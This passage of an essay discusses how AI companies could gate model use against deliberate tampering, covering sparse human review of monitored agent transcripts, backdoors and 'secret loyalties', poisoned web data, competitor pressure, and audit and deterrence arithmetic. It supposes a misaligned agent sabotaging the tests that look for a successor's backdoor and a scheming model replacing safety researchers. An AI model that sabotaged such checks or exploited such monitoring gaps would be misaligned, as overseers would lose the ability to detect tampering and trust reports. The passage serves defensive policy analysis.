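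*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) shows how much internal work a gate on public release would miss. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of those each week, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could sabotage the tests meant to find a backdoor in its successor. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier primer on internal deployment, raises the possibility of a company unknowingly replacing its safety researchers with a scheming model.

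The obvious answer is to move the gate so that a new model has to pass it before writing training code, generating training data or judging other models. The company could still test the model in isolation, which is necessary to find out whether it is safe. *Beware delaying public deployment* goes further and suggests that when models are close to automating AI research, companies should release them to the public before using them for that research. This would give outsiders a chance to find problems first, but it would conflict with any gate that puts public release last.

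A gate on internal use is harder to enforce because outsiders can't see when a company starts using a model. Pistillo and colleagues ask a US government body to set standards for reporting how much research, review and decision-making companies have handed to AI agents. They find that people still make the major decisions about releases, but expect companies to begin delegating some of these decisions soon. If an AI agent decided whether its successor passed the gate, tampering with that agent could let the successor through.

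### Competitors who do not wait

A company that waits may lose customers and influence to one that doesn't. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause, allowing a company to drop its promise if a rival outside the scheme is close to building a more capable model. But a rival's progress does not make the company's own model less likely to have been tampered with, and the rival's government may be the attacker. If so, the company would be dropping its checks when that government had the most to gain from a backdoor.

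Companies could instead agree to wait together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes this for dangerous capabilities and cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom thought leading AI companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous ones. The survey didn't cover undetected tampering, and support might be much lower for a pause prompted by a weak test than for one prompted by a detected danger.

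Developers of open-weight models are the hardest to bring in, since there are many of them in several countries and any one of them can publish a model. But customers can set their own requirements. A bank or a government department can refuse any model that lacks a signed bundle, a data record and a passed exercise, whether or not its developer waited. Banerjee and Aarne expect their proposed standards to serve as benchmarks for government purchasing. These requirements don't protect people who download a poisoned model without checking it.

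### Do defenders have an advantage?

Banerjee argues in his May 2026 post that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which a model develops bad goals without anyone planting them. If he is right, a gate for deliberate tampering could open sooner than one that required a solution to misalignment. He gives five reasons:

- Defenders can plant loyalties themselves and study the traces. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, since the traces may not exist, and a defender may not know the attacker's method.
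- An attacker will probably direct an AI researcher to do the technical work, so companies can watch for the instructions. This misses poison from the public web, and Banerjee himself notes that senior executives can bypass monitoring.
- One attacker is unlikely to reach every company, so models from different companies can check one another. Poisoned web pages could reach several companies at once, however, and Banerjee thinks one company will probably pull ahead of all the others.
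- After catching an attacker, a company can lock that person out and train again. This works less well against governments, which can send someone else.
- There are few plausible beneficiaries. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority ones, such as heads of AI companies and senior officials, and 500 to 2,000 if the list includes technical insiders.

The short list of names would help an auditor most. Testing 25 possible beneficiaries would take 5,000 audits, compared with the earlier estimate of 20,000 for 100, while testing 2,000 would take 400,000. But the auditor also has to guess what activates the loyalty, and the number of possible conditions has no obvious limit.

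Banerjee wants the chance of getting caught, and the punishment, to be high enough that attackers don't try to give models secret loyalties. He does not expect defenders to make such loyalties impossible. Even a poor detector might deter some attackers. With a 20% chance of detection each time, an insider who made five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of getting caught at least once. If that prospect halved the share of tampered models from 1% to 0.5%, the chance that a model that passed had been tampered with would fall to about 0.42%, a much bigger improvement than screening alone achieves. Deterrence depends on investigators being able to trace the tampering to a person they can punish, which is least likely when the attacker works for a foreign government.
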